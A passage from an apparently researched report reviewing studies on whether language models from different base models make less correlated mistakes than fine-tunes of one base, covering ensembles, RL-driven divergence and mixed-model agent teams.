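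Faulty labels could produce much of this correlation. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that each model independently makes a real mistake on 4% of the pairs. Each model then appears to be right about 92% of the time, and any two have an error correlation of 0.46, because both are marked wrong when they correctly answer a mislabeled pair. By the same arithmetic, the error correlation between one of these models and a model that appears to be right 66% of the time would be only 0.10. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07 between their frontier models and small open models of about that accuracy. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels have little effect. On a test that frontier models have nearly mastered, wrong labels may account for a larger share of their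 apparent mistakes.

On a second set of 300 pairs, which was much harder for the frontier models, the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok models correlated at 0.60 and those of the three Gemini models at 0.32. Here too, an "error" may sometimes be a reasonable disagreement with the people who wrote the labels. Among small models, using a different base did lower the correlation. The errors of two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

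Two models from different families can be more alike in their errors than two from the same family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) tested open models on 300 claims with fixed evidence and four possible verdicts. It measured error consistency, which is similar to κp but simpler because it counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Error consistency was 0.78 between Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, but 0.52 between the 27B and 9B Qwen models. On the 124 claims that the 27B Qwen model and Gemma both got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 115 times. For comparison, error consistency was 0.83 between the 9B model and a vote of five of its own answers, each given with the evidence in a different order.

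The same study tested a second base model as a reviewer of the first one's work. In one procedure, Qwen proposed findings and an auditor decided which to accept. Replacing a Qwen auditor with Gemma did not make the accepted verdicts more independent of Qwen's own judgment. The verdicts' error consistency with Qwen's judgment was 0.54 when Gemma audited and 0.43 when Qwen did, a difference within the margin of error.

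Much of this similarity comes from a shared tendency to answer "not enough information." The 27B Qwen model gave that answer on 151 of the 300 claims, often because the evidence left out a detail such as a name, and the annotators were less strict. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt on the 9B model and suggest that a different prompt might have changed the result. A developer could correct a habit like this for much less than the cost of pretraining again. The habit could also undermine a mixed-base team if nobody notices that both bases have it.

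By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated at only 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly lie between about −0.13 and 0.36, but even the upper end is well below 0.6. Strong models from different developers can evidently fail quite differently on some kinds of work. Even on Hugging Face, the traits in Kim and colleagues' regression explain only 34% of the variation between pairs of models, so a developer would have to measure its own two base models on its own research tasks.

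### Where the shared mistakes come from

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in particular geometric calculations. Pretraining a second model does not remove the steps in a task that are easy to get wrong in the same way.

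Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and obtained 48 working programs. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be different. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, the failures were identical in 65% of pairs written with the same agent product (34 of 52) and 55% of pairs written with different ones (87 of 158). Most of these products ran only their own developer's models, so using models from different developers seems to have helped a little.

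Voting helped even though the failures were correlated. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for 218 of the average of 387, so most of the improvement came from outvoting it.

Sutskever's explanation, that companies pretrain on much the same data, fits most of these results, but none of the studies tests it directly. Spiro found a hint that models inherit mistakes from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same topics as the models. But the comparison covered only five topics, so the match could be a coincidence. Models may also learn from text that other models wrote. Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer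 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but models this similar probably share more than web pages. Goel and colleagues tried to avoid such connections by comparing only models from different developers, but this doesn't rule out that one company trained on a rival's output.

The evidence on post-training is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. Hossain and colleagues tested this more directly by using reinforcement learning to train three small open models as judges. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was light and left the base weights frozen, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from the much heavier post-training of frontier models. Goel and colleagues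 also found that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, might not be enough to make models differ.

None of these studies compares two bases that one company pretrained on deliberately different data, though that is the most promising way to add a second base. Such a pair could differ more than today's rival models do if shared data causes most of the overlap in mistakes, but even very different data would change little if the tasks themselves cause it.

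### Similar answers to open-ended questions

The variety of experiments that two base models propose depends on whether they have different ideas. Tieman and Markou report that *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended answers, found substantial similarity of meaning between different models. Tieman and Markou also measured this similarity themselves, using 100 prompts from the same collection and a standard score on which identical meanings get 1. Every pair of their 38 models scored between 0.61 and 0.84. Some similarity is inevitable because answers to the same prompt share a subject, so a comparison with people is more informative. *We're different, we're the same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

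Models that give different answers to open-ended questions don't necessarily make different mistakes. In Tieman and Markou's data, pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared as many failures, beyond chance, as pairs whose answers differed least. A cruder comparison of the text predicted shared failures better. They compressed two answers together, as a zip program would, and measured how much shorter the result was than when they compressed the answers separately. The more patterns the texts share, the more space this saves. After they adjusted for how often each character occurs, the excess of shared failures was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 with accuracy and meaning held constant), but the test requires only the models' ordinary answers, so a developer could use it as an easy first check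 on whether a second base model is likely to fail differently.

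## How far apart can fine-tunes of one base model be trained?

Fine-tunes of one base model start from identical weights, so any difference between them must come from post-training. If only the random seed changes, they end up very similar. Training them on different problems, examples or rewards makes them differ more, sometimes enough that they solve the same problem by different methods. But in the few direct comparisons, all on small models, repeating the pretraining made the models' mistakes more independent than varying the fine-tuning did. A recent attempt to deliberately make language models differ mostly changed how they wrote.

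### Why fine-tunes stay close together

A network's possible weight settings can be thought of as locations in a landscape whose height is the loss. Training from different random starting points usually leads into different valleys, but fine-tuning starts in a valley that pretraining has already found and tends to stay there. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, explained why this matters by combining two earlier findings: networks that start from separate random weights learn quite different functions, while fine-tuned networks stay in the region around their common starting point.

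A rough calculation shows what this does to mistakes. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, and let fine-tuning add Δ₁ to make one model and Δ₂ to make another. If both changes are small, the two models' outputs on a question x differ by about

∇f(x, θ₀) · (Δ₁ − Δ₂),

where f is the output and ∇f measures how it responds to each weight. When both models train on the same examples, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are nearly the same and little is left after the subtraction. Both models also inherit f(x, θ₀), including any mistake in it that their fine-tuning doesn't correct. The approximation breaks down for large changes, so the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier models now go through could separate fine-tunes more than this suggests.

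In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) found that changing the random seed between fine-tunes achieves little. They repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each new seed changed the order of the examples, the connections that training temporarily switched off, and the initial weights of a small output layer. A single model was right 83.5% of the time on average, and a team of five was right 84.3% of the time. When they removed a different 30% of the weights before each run, single models did no worse and the team reached 85.1%, so fine-tunes of one base could be more varied than new seeds alone made them. But the method failed on four other tasks, where the pruned networks were usually weaker and that loss canceled the gain.

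### Older comparisons with separately pretrained models

Mustafa and colleagues compared the two routes on 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 labeled examples each. For each method, they could fine-tune 60 models per task and choose up to 15 for a team. All the pretrained networks had the same architecture.

| How the models in the team differ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No team, one fine-tuned model | 70.6% |
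| One base, different random image alterations in fine-tuning | 73.7% |
| One base, different seeds in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| One base, different training settings in fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| Bases pretrained on different parts of the data | 76.4% |
| Bases pretrained with different seeds on the same data | 76.5% |
| Both kinds of bases, with different image alterations in fine-tuning | 77.6% |

Teams built from several bases did better than teams built from one, but a single base gave most of the gain. The best single-base team scored 5.0 points above a single model, and a team of bases pretrained with different seeds scored 5.9 points above it. Some of the 5.0 points may come from better training settings rather than variety. Pretraining again with a new seed thus added about one point, and giving each base a different part of the data added no more than that on average. The advantage of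 varied pretraining was larger on unfamiliar material, reaching 2.2 points on altered versions of ImageNet. This is a reason to use several bases for a research workforce, which mostly works on questions that its training data doesn't answer.

The closest equivalent for text comes from Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. They compared a small language model pretrained on Wikipedia and books with one of the same design pretrained only on the text of the task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Exactly one of two fine-tunes was right on 6–7% of the questions when both came from the same pretrained model, and on 14.8% when they came from different ones.

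Together with the models' accuracies (78.4% and 82.3%), these figures imply an error correlation of 0.78–0.80 between fine-tunes of one base and 0.54 between fine-tunes of different bases. These are close to the 0.8 and 0.6 in the earlier worked example. The gap was smaller on other tasks, such as sorting online forum questions by topic, where the same calculation gives 0.88 and 0.79. Lower correlation also did little for accuracy. A mixed pair beat both kinds of same-base pair on only four of eight tasks, and never by more than 0.7 points. The fine-tunes in this study differed only by chance, so deliberate specialization could lower the within-base correlation. But the two pretraining datasets probably differed far more than those of two frontier models from one company would.

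In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers to find which changes in training make models differ most. They paired a standard classifier with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest when the two differed only in their random starting weights. It was progressively higher for differences in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order. The standard model was right 76.5% of the time alone and 83.4% when paired with ALIGN, which was right 75.5% of the time alone and had learned from a separately collected set of web images and captions.

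This seems to contradict Mustafa and colleagues, who gained nothing on average by dividing the data between bases. But they divided one collection of images and kept the same objective, while ALIGN used different data and a different objective. A developer that pays for a second base would probably get more variety by training it on data that wasn't used for the first than on another mixture of the same sources. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current frontier models, because the models studied were image classifiers and early language models, which were tiny by comparison and had not gone through the kind of reinforcement learning that frontier models now receive.

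### Training copies on their own work

A developer can also let copies diverge by training each one on its own output. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with three copies of a model and 500 problems, without using the correct answers. Each copy answers every problem alone, then reads a summary of the other copies' answers and answers again. The method treats the majority's final answer as correct. These discussions supply the training data for three generators, which write first answers, and three critics, which revise them.

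Each generator trains only on its own copy's first answers, and only on those that match the vote. Since the copies drew their words at random, they solved some problems in different ways, and training on separate sets of answers makes those chance differences permanent. Each critic trains on one copy's whole sequence of answers if the last one matches the vote. Some of these sequences begin with a wrong answer, so the critic learns both to correct mistakes and to leave right answers alone. The six models then discuss the problems together, generators first, and their answers become the data for the next round.

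Subramaniam and colleagues tested teams of separate fine-tunes of one base model on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 58.8% after one round of training to 66.0% after five for the team built from Microsoft's Phi-3, and from 22.5% to 28.2% for a team built from Mistral 7B. When they instead trained one fine-tune on all the data and ran copies of it, accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell. The copies' answers also grew more alike from round to round, while those of the separate fine-tunes did not. Raising the temperature, or giving copies of one model different identities, did not work as well as training separate fine-tunes.

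After one round, the full method beat copies of the single fine-tune by 2 to 5 points on this test, depending on the model. But when Subramaniam and colleagues tried the method without trained critics, it did slightly or clearly worse than the single fine-tune with all four models. So the early advantage seems to come from training some models to review answers rather than from having several different generators propose them. The researchers did not repeat this comparison after five rounds, when the generators had had more time to diverge.

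*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* by Hodel and West (2025) also studies repeated training on models' own output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 fine-tunes of one small base model. In each of ten rounds, the fine-tunes wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again as the next training set. They scored the models by perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on real text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, four models did best. With a larger base model (350 million parameters), the best number rose to 16.

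This suggests that the longer a workforce learns from its own results, the more it can gain from using several fine-tunes. But perplexity measures how well each model predicts text, not whether the group has more ideas. Each model in a larger group also trains on less text per round, which helps once the text has become poor. Hodel and West accept that this contributes to the effect but do not think it explains all of it. In one variation, they combined different model families instead of dividing the data, and the early advantage of a single model could disappear.

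### Does reinforcement learning lead to different methods?

Sutskever suggested that models begin to differ in reinforcement learning. One developer can exploit this only if RL on different problems or with different rewards teaches fine-tunes different ways of working. RL usually first makes a single model's answers less varied. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a fine-tune trained with RL on mathematics. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and grouped them by method, ignoring notation and wording. The average number of methods per question was 3.24 for the base model and 2.66 for the fine-tune. Wording narrows far more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that 16 answers from a smaller Qwen model had 15.6 distinct openings before RL and 3.2 after it.

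Yet 12.7% of the fine-tune's answers used a method that did not appear among the base's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the fine-tune's answers used a faster binary search. RL may not have introduced these methods, since a method that the base uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. But a research team would still notice the difference, because it can make little use of ideas that a model rarely produces.

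Fine-tunes of the same base can diverge when they are trained on different problems. Cheng and colleagues trained one Qwen fine-tune on mathematics and another on the same mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. When each model had up to 1,024 attempts at a set of programming contest problems, one fine-tune solved more of them than the base and the other solved fewer. The effect of training also depends on the base. The same mathematics problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

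Cheng and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. Suppose the base solves a problem x by method z with probability π₀(z). RL on a set of training problems favors the methods that worked on the training problems most like x. Call these methods S. In the limit of long training,

π_RL(z) = π₀(z)/π₀(S) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise,

where π₀(S) is the total probability that the base gave to the methods in S. Suppose the base uses four methods with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A fine-tune whose training favors the first and third methods will use them 77% and 23% of the time. Another whose training favors the second and fourth will use those 86% and 14% of the time. The two fine-tunes now have no method in common, although neither does anything that the base didn't do already. If both train on the same problems, S is the same for both and they end up identical.

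In this model, supervised fine-tuning separates fine-tunes more sharply than RL does, because it keeps only the methods in its examples, whereas RL keeps every method that works equally well on the training problems. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore give each fine-tune its own approach, but it also makes a fine-tune more likely to forget how to do other things. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a consistent experimental result. Models were first trained on examples of reasoning forward from the given facts, backward from the result, or both. RL then improved the methods in those examples, and models trained on both learned when to use each. A developer could therefore train its fine-tunes on different examples first, then use RL to strengthen the differences.

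RL can also build methods that the base almost never uses. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) showed this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using a puzzle in which a model shortens a string of symbols step by step. They wrote all the pretraining data, so they knew which rules the model had seen. On the two hardest levels, the usual steps took up too much space, and the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut. The pretraining data determined whether these shortcuts emerged. If the same holds for research, RL could build different methods from two bases with different pretraining data, even if neither base can solve the problem at first.

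The reward also affects how much variety survives training. *SARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers quickly made a model's choices predictable, while rewarding the way its reasoning steps connect kept them varied for most of training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewarded answers for being good and for differing in meaning from other answers to the same prompt, and found that quality improved as well. Both results concern variety within one model, so they don't show that separate fine-tunes would differ from each other, though such rewards may reduce the need for several fine-tunes.

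Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to produce that difference directly in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five fine-tunes of one base together on mathematics. Their starting point is to maximize

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²),

where fᵢ is how well model i does, bᵢ is a list of numbers describing its behavior, ℓ sets how far apart two models must be to count as different, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Two good models that behave alike incur a penalty, so training pushes them apart. Taken literally, this formula can reward a model for getting worse if that makes it different, much like the rewards for disagreement that Abe and colleagues tested. Hedayatian and colleagues therefore always gave the mathematics reward its full weight.

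The five fine-tunes became much more varied than five trained independently and lost only about one point of accuracy, but together they solved no more problems than the independent five. One attached code to its solutions, another wrote in bulleted lists, and two wrote plain prose. Hedayatian and colleagues say the differences were mostly "in presentation rather than in strategy", and attribute this to the hand-picked features used to measure variety. Training increases whatever kind of difference the developer measures. A research team would need a measure that distinguishes one hypothesis or experimental design from another, which is much harder to define than the share of an answer that is code.

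### Does one base already contain enough variety?

There is a case for expecting far more diversity from a single base. Human researchers differ partly because each has read a small, unusual selection of books and papers. A base model has learned from the writing of a huge number of people who disagree with one another, so their ways of thinking may all be present in its weights. If so, fine-tuning only has to bring out a different one in each specialist, and a second base may add little.

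The best support comes from *Neural Thickets* by Gan and Isola (2026), who changed the weights of pretrained models by small random amounts. This almost always made small models worse, but as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a rising share of the changes improved performance on a given task. The altered models were also more specialized at larger sizes. For example, a change that helped most with chemistry could make a model worse at mathematics. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, a vote among the best 50 of thousands of random variants mostly matched or beat standard RL with the same training compute, although running 50 models takes much more compute per answer.

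Fine-tunes can stay close together in weights and still be good at different things, which weakens the argument that a short distance between them means little diversity. Larger models seem to have more of these specialists close to their own weights. But some of the specialists' improvement came from better formatting of their answers. A model that is better at chemistry than at mathematics also won't necessarily have different ideas about a chemistry problem.

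If a model already contains the variety, a prompt might be enough to bring it out. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) tested a version of this in a simulated social network, where five models from different companies took turns playing 43 characters. When four models shared a network, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and the character explained 5.6%. A simple classifier identified a text's model from its wording 92% of the time and its character 33% of the time. Identifying the character is much harder, however, because guessing would succeed 2.3% of the time, compared with 20% for the model.

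A prompted character is therefore a weak substitute for a different model, at least in style and popularity. Roytburg and Ippolito did not measure mistakes or research ideas. Their characters came from prompts, so the result doesn't show how different a character would be after fine-tuning. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because each model had gone through its own company's post-training, which may account for much of its distinctive style. A fairer test would give several fine-tunes of one base as much separate post-training as rival companies give their models.

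It is also easier to select for useful ideas than against errors. A developer can find a useful but neglected method by training on problems where it succeeds, but can't easily select against a mistake that nobody has noticed, because no example or reward marks it as one. Fine-tuning also has little to select from if the pretraining data lacked variety. Gan and Isola illustrated this with small networks that learned to continue curves. Slightly altered copies continued the same curve in many different ways when pretraining had included waves, lines and steps, but nearly all of them drew the same line when it had included only straight lines.

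## Do teams built on several base models outperform teams built on one?

Mixed-base teams usually do better than the average single-base team built on the same models, but often no better than a team built on the best of them. When the models are about equally strong, mixing them has added several points in some tests and nothing in others. Two prominent experiments seem to contradict each other, largely because one compared the mixture with the best model and the other with an average. Neither these experiments nor the few tests on stronger models compare separate bases with fine-tunes of one base at the same cost.

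### Six models, or one model six times

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for mixing language models. In its method, several models called proposers each answer a question. Another model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a new one, and the process can repeat in further layers. The researchers had noticed that a model writes a better answer after seeing other models' answers, even when those are worse than what it would have written alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 everyday instructions, a three-layer team of six open models scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The score is how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the response to GPT-4's own, with a correction for length.

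Wang and colleagues attributed part of the gain to variety. With two layers and the same aggregator, six answers from six models scored 61.3%, while six answers from one model scored 56.7%. That one model was probably Qwen1.5-110B, which has exactly the same score in another table, where each of the six models is used as the only proposer. The single-proposer teams in that table average 57.4%, about four points below the mixture, but the best of them, using WizardLM-2, scores 63.8%, 2.5 points above it.

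Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested the claim by sampling the best model repeatedly, a method they call Self-MoA. Self-MoA with six answers from WizardLM-2 scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture. WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% alone and the other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixture replaced five of WizardLM-2's answers with answers from weaker models. Adding a third layer raised the mixture's score to 65.4% but required 13 model calls per question instead of 7. WizardLM-2 and Mixtral-Instruct, which scored 30.2%, are both fine-tunes of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, so a weak base doesn't explain all the low scores.

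The winning team still used two base models. WizardLM-2 wrote the answers, and Qwen1.5-110B combined them, as it did for the mixture. In Wang and colleagues' tests, WizardLM-2 was the best at writing answers but mediocre at combining them. A second base may therefore help more in a different role than as another source of answers. Li and colleagues also ran a stricter single-base test with two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 2, each of which wrote and combined its own answers. Their scores rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0%.

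### Teams of specialists

AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, but a research workforce needs correct answers. Li and colleagues also used three tests with known answers and three small models, each the best at one of the tests: Qwen2-7B at general knowledge, Qwen2-Math-7B at competition mathematics and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite at predicting what short programs do. On each test, combining six answers from the best model for that test beat all 13 mixtures of models they tried. With the same aggregator, the lead over the best mixture was 0.1 points in general knowledge, 0.8 in mathematics and 3.8 in code.

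They then built a test to favor mixtures, with equal shares of all three kinds of question, unlabeled. DeepSeek-Coder, the best of the three models overall, scored 59.7% when sampled six times. Only two of the 13 mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Sending each question to the right specialist raised the score to 62.7%. A research workforce usually knows whether a task is coding or mathematics, so it can assign tasks to specialists without pooling their answers, and those specialists could be fine-tunes of one base model.

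To estimate how much quality and variety each matter, Li and colleagues fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ

to about 70 teams on each test. Here t is the team's accuracy, q is the average accuracy of its proposers, and d is the Vendi score, an estimate of how many really different answers the team produced. One standard deviation more quality went with 2.6 more points in general knowledge, 4.5 in code and 4.7 in mathematics. For variety, the figures were 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Variety does help when quality stays the same, but these figures are not the value of a second base. Some of the variety came from raising the temperature, and the size of a standard deviation depends on which teams the researchers chose to test.

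A smaller experiment shows more directly how good a second base model has to be. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B to general-knowledge questions, then added answers from another model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2, raised the team's accuracy by around 2%, while adding DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5% weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5%. Both results match the break-even arithmetic.

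### A large gain from different bases

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found a much larger benefit from mixing. They built teams of 2 to 16 agents from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. To separate two sources of variety, they varied the base models and also gave some teams personas, which are prompts that tell one agent it is an expert mathematician, another that it is a careful logician, and so on. These are the results when the agents answered separately and voted:

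| Team | Best accuracy at any size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 65.5% | 16 |
| Copies with different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different bases | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different bases and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Letting the agents debate for four rounds gave almost the same peaks. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's summary reports an average of 67.3% for four agents from different bases, while its separate results for the seven benchmarks average 70.0%. The two-agent team's lead may also come partly from leaving out the weakest base, since a team of two can include only two of the three.

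Personas added only half a point to teams of copies but more than five to teams with different bases. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) may help explain why. Seven different models discussed a project in a group chat, and judges recorded how often each one led, agreed or made technical proposals. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the models' similarity averaged 0.56, compared with 0.85 for copies of one model. When El Kandoussi removed the two-line prompt that told each model its name and who else was present, the mixed group's similarity rose to 0.89. Differences between bases may therefore need a suitable prompt to appear. But El Kandoussi measured only behavior in conversation, not whether the mixed groups did better work.

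### What the effective channel count measures

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a simple model, in which a team's performance depends on how many independent lines of evidence it has and not on how many agents. They call each line a channel, and assume that it has a probability α of revealing any given piece of the evidence needed for the answer. After K channels, the uncertainty that remains is on average at most

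(1 − α)^K

of what it was at the start. If α is 0.3, one channel leaves 70% of the uncertainty, two leave 49% and four leave 24%. Extra copies soon stop helping because they add agents but hardly any channels. The model can't predict when mixing does harm, though, because a channel in it may reveal nothing but never misleads the team, as DeepSeek-Coder apparently did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

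To estimate the number of channels without knowing the right answers, Yang and colleagues turn each agent's full answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate the similarity of every pair of answers, arrange the results in a square table and divide it by the number of answers. If the table's eigenvalues are λⱼ, the effective channel count is

K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ.

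Identical answers count as one channel, and n completely unrelated answers count as n. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 channels. The Vendi score uses the same formula, so the two studies that seem to disagree about diversity measured it in much the same way.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, the count does not rise in step with accuracy:

| Team (voting) | Effective channels | Accuracy |
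|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Copies with different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different bases | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different bases and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas increased the count more than three times as much as different bases did, but they improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, while different bases improved it by 2.5. This is probably because the count reflects how differently the answers read. A "mathematician" and a "logician" running on the same weights can explain the same mistake in two ways, so their answers look varied. Two bases can write similar explanations and still be wrong on different questions. In Tieman and Markou's data, models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer failures, which fits this explanation.

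Yang and colleagues suggest instead that only variety among correct answers matters. Across their experiments, the number of agents and the type of team together explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the channel count of the correct answers raised this to 39%, and adding that of the wrong answers as well barely changed it. But on ARC, personas also increased the count among correct answers more than different bases did (by 0.14 vs. 0.04), so the distinction doesn't resolve the puzzle. Part of the relationship is also automatic, because a team gets a higher count just by being right more often. At a similarity of 0.9, two correct answers count as 1.22 channels and eight count as 1.60.

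This measure could easily mislead a developer choosing between fine-tunes and separate bases. Fine-tunes that write in different styles might score higher than two bases and still make the same mistakes as each other.

### Better than the average, or better than the best?

Yang and colleagues compared their mixed-base teams with the average of three single-base teams, while Li and colleagues compared theirs with the best. That choice can determine whether the same results favor mixing. Wang and colleagues' six-model mixture, for example, beat the average but not the best. The same was true of an even mixture of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, which on their own answered 66.4% and 66.2% of general-knowledge questions correctly. When Li and colleagues sampled six answers and had Qwen2 combine them, accuracy was 71.3% with all six from Llama, 69.0% with all six from Qwen2, and 70.7% with three from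 each.

Models of unequal strength make the difference between the two baselines larger. Li and colleagues' six models were very unequal, which explains much of the mixture's poor result. Yang and colleagues' three models were close, at least on a benchmark of formal logic for which they published each model's results. Sixteen copies of each, without personas, scored between 42% and 44%. The table compares the mixed-base team with whichever single-base team did best at that size, with all teams voting:

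| Agents | Best single base | Mixed bases | Best single base, with personas | Mixed bases, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 43.7% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 44.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Without personas, the mixture led the best single-base team by 0 to 5.6 points, so averaging alone does not explain its advantage here. With personas, the difference ranged from −1.6 to +4.0 points. The benchmark has 126 questions, so four points is about five questions. Picking the best single-base team after seeing the results also gives the single-base side a small advantage from luck.

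The mixture's lead looks far larger in debate, where it reached 14.3 points with eight agents and personas (53.2% vs. 38.9%). However, debate made the Qwen and Llama teams worse, though it usually helped the Mistral ones. Eight Llama agents with personas scored 35.7% after debating but 52.4% when they voted, so a developer with only Llama could have nearly matched the mixture's score by skipping the debate.

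The choice of baseline and the strength of the models therefore explain most of the conflict. But both studies include models of nearly equal strength, and the mixture beat the best single-base team in one study and scored half a point lower in the other. Mixing may help more with voting than with an aggregator, because an aggregator can already pick out the best parts of several answers from one model. With only one test on each side, chance is an equally good explanation.

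Other mixed teams also look less impressive when compared with their best member. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) compared two ways to form teams. Votes among different ChatGPT models scored 3.7 points below the best member on average, and votes among different LLaMA models scored 10.5 points below. Votes among answers to different interpretations of the question did better, scoring 1.4 points below for ChatGPT and 11.1 points above for LLaMA. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking study, the most successful procedure had a small Qwen model audit a large one's findings. This was 10.0 points more accurate than the large model judging alone, but the small model reached the same accuracy by itself in 46 seconds.

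If a developer can tell in advance which of its models is best at a task, that model is the right baseline for judging a mixture. On a new research question, the developer may have no way to tell, and the average across its models is then a fairer estimate of what it would get by choosing one.

The formal logic results also show that prompts can sometimes provide much of the benefit of a second base model, although personas hardly helped copies across the seven benchmarks. Some of the benefit of personas has little to do with variety. Two GPT-5-mini agents without personas got none of the formal logic questions right, whereas guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, so there was probably a problem with the format of their answers. With personas they reached 36%. Giving an agent a different job is likely to be more useful than giving it an identity. *Do We Need Frontier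 Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that one model using 12 prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of a proof's correctness, judged proofs better than the same model using its best prompt 12 times. Putting all 12 instructions into a single prompt gave no such benefit.

### Tests with frontier models

The models in these experiments were far behind the frontier, and most were small. The Japanese company Sakana AI has run one of the few tests that mix leading models and also report a single-model control. It extended a search method that *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduced for one model. The method builds a tree of attempted solutions, and at each step it either generates a new solution or tries to improve an existing one. To choose between these options, it keeps a probability distribution over each option's likely score, draws a score from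 each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. Most of the effort therefore goes into promising attempts, but the others are still tried occasionally.

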